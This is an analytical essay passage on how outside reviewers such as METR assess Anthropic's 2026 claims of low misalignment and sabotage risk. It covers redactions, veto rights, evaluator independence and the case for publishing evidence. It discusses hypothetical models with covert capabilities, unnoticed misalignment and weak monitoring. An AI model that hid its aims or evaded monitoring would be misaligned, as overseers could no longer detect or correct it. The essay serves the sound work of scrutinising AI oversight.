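This arithmetic can't be done for some of the most important verdicts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. We have no sample of past catastrophes to calculate a false-accept rate from, so readers depend on the argument and on whoever has examined it. METR published a review on 20 October.

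The report's argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports the second of these with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

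Measurements may well support these claims, but METR did not repeat the measurements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR therefore relied on a document written by the company under review.

METR's best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A claim about what a model cannot do is usually easier to ground than one about what it would do, because testers can give the model hard tasks and watch it fail. But the argument from limited capabilities will weaken as models improve.

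Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a concern about the false-accept rate. A procedure that would return "low risk" whatever the actual risk gives no information about that risk.

METR saw examples in Anthropic's internal report that the company left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers know about the omission only from METR, and they can't inspect the examples to decide whether they agree.

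Anthropic wrote the claims, selected the evidence and had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes but none to their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the veto is still a concern because a blocked review may never become public, which would make the published reviews a selected sample.

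Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the review, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and says Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

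If these ties had any effect, they would make METR more lenient. The criticisms in the October review are easier to trust than the agreement, because a lenient judge would have had reason to leave them out. Someone who accepts Gyges's argument can still learn from METR that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, but should want other support for the conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic's report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude may find errors in the reasoning, but it has hardly any independence as a judge of whether Claude models are misaligned.

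Observing a model in use gives some further support, though less than it might seem. When METR (2026) agreed in February that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it relied partly on several weeks of use without a major incident. That record is evidence against frequent major incidents, but a model with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would go two months without causing one 99.8% of the time.

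METR had much better access for its next assessment, which addressed a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks inside the company, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

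In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not see it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

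METR published its October verdict on misalignment uncut, but the evidence for it was thin. The evidence for its November verdict on research speed was much richer, but outsiders can't see most of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement as well. Publication would also let outsiders tell good evaluators from friendly ones.

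The November assessment strengthens Cotra's case, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists might have read it differently. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a legitimate concern, and Cotra allows for some redaction. As a partial remedy, METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see for which conclusions they have to trust METR.
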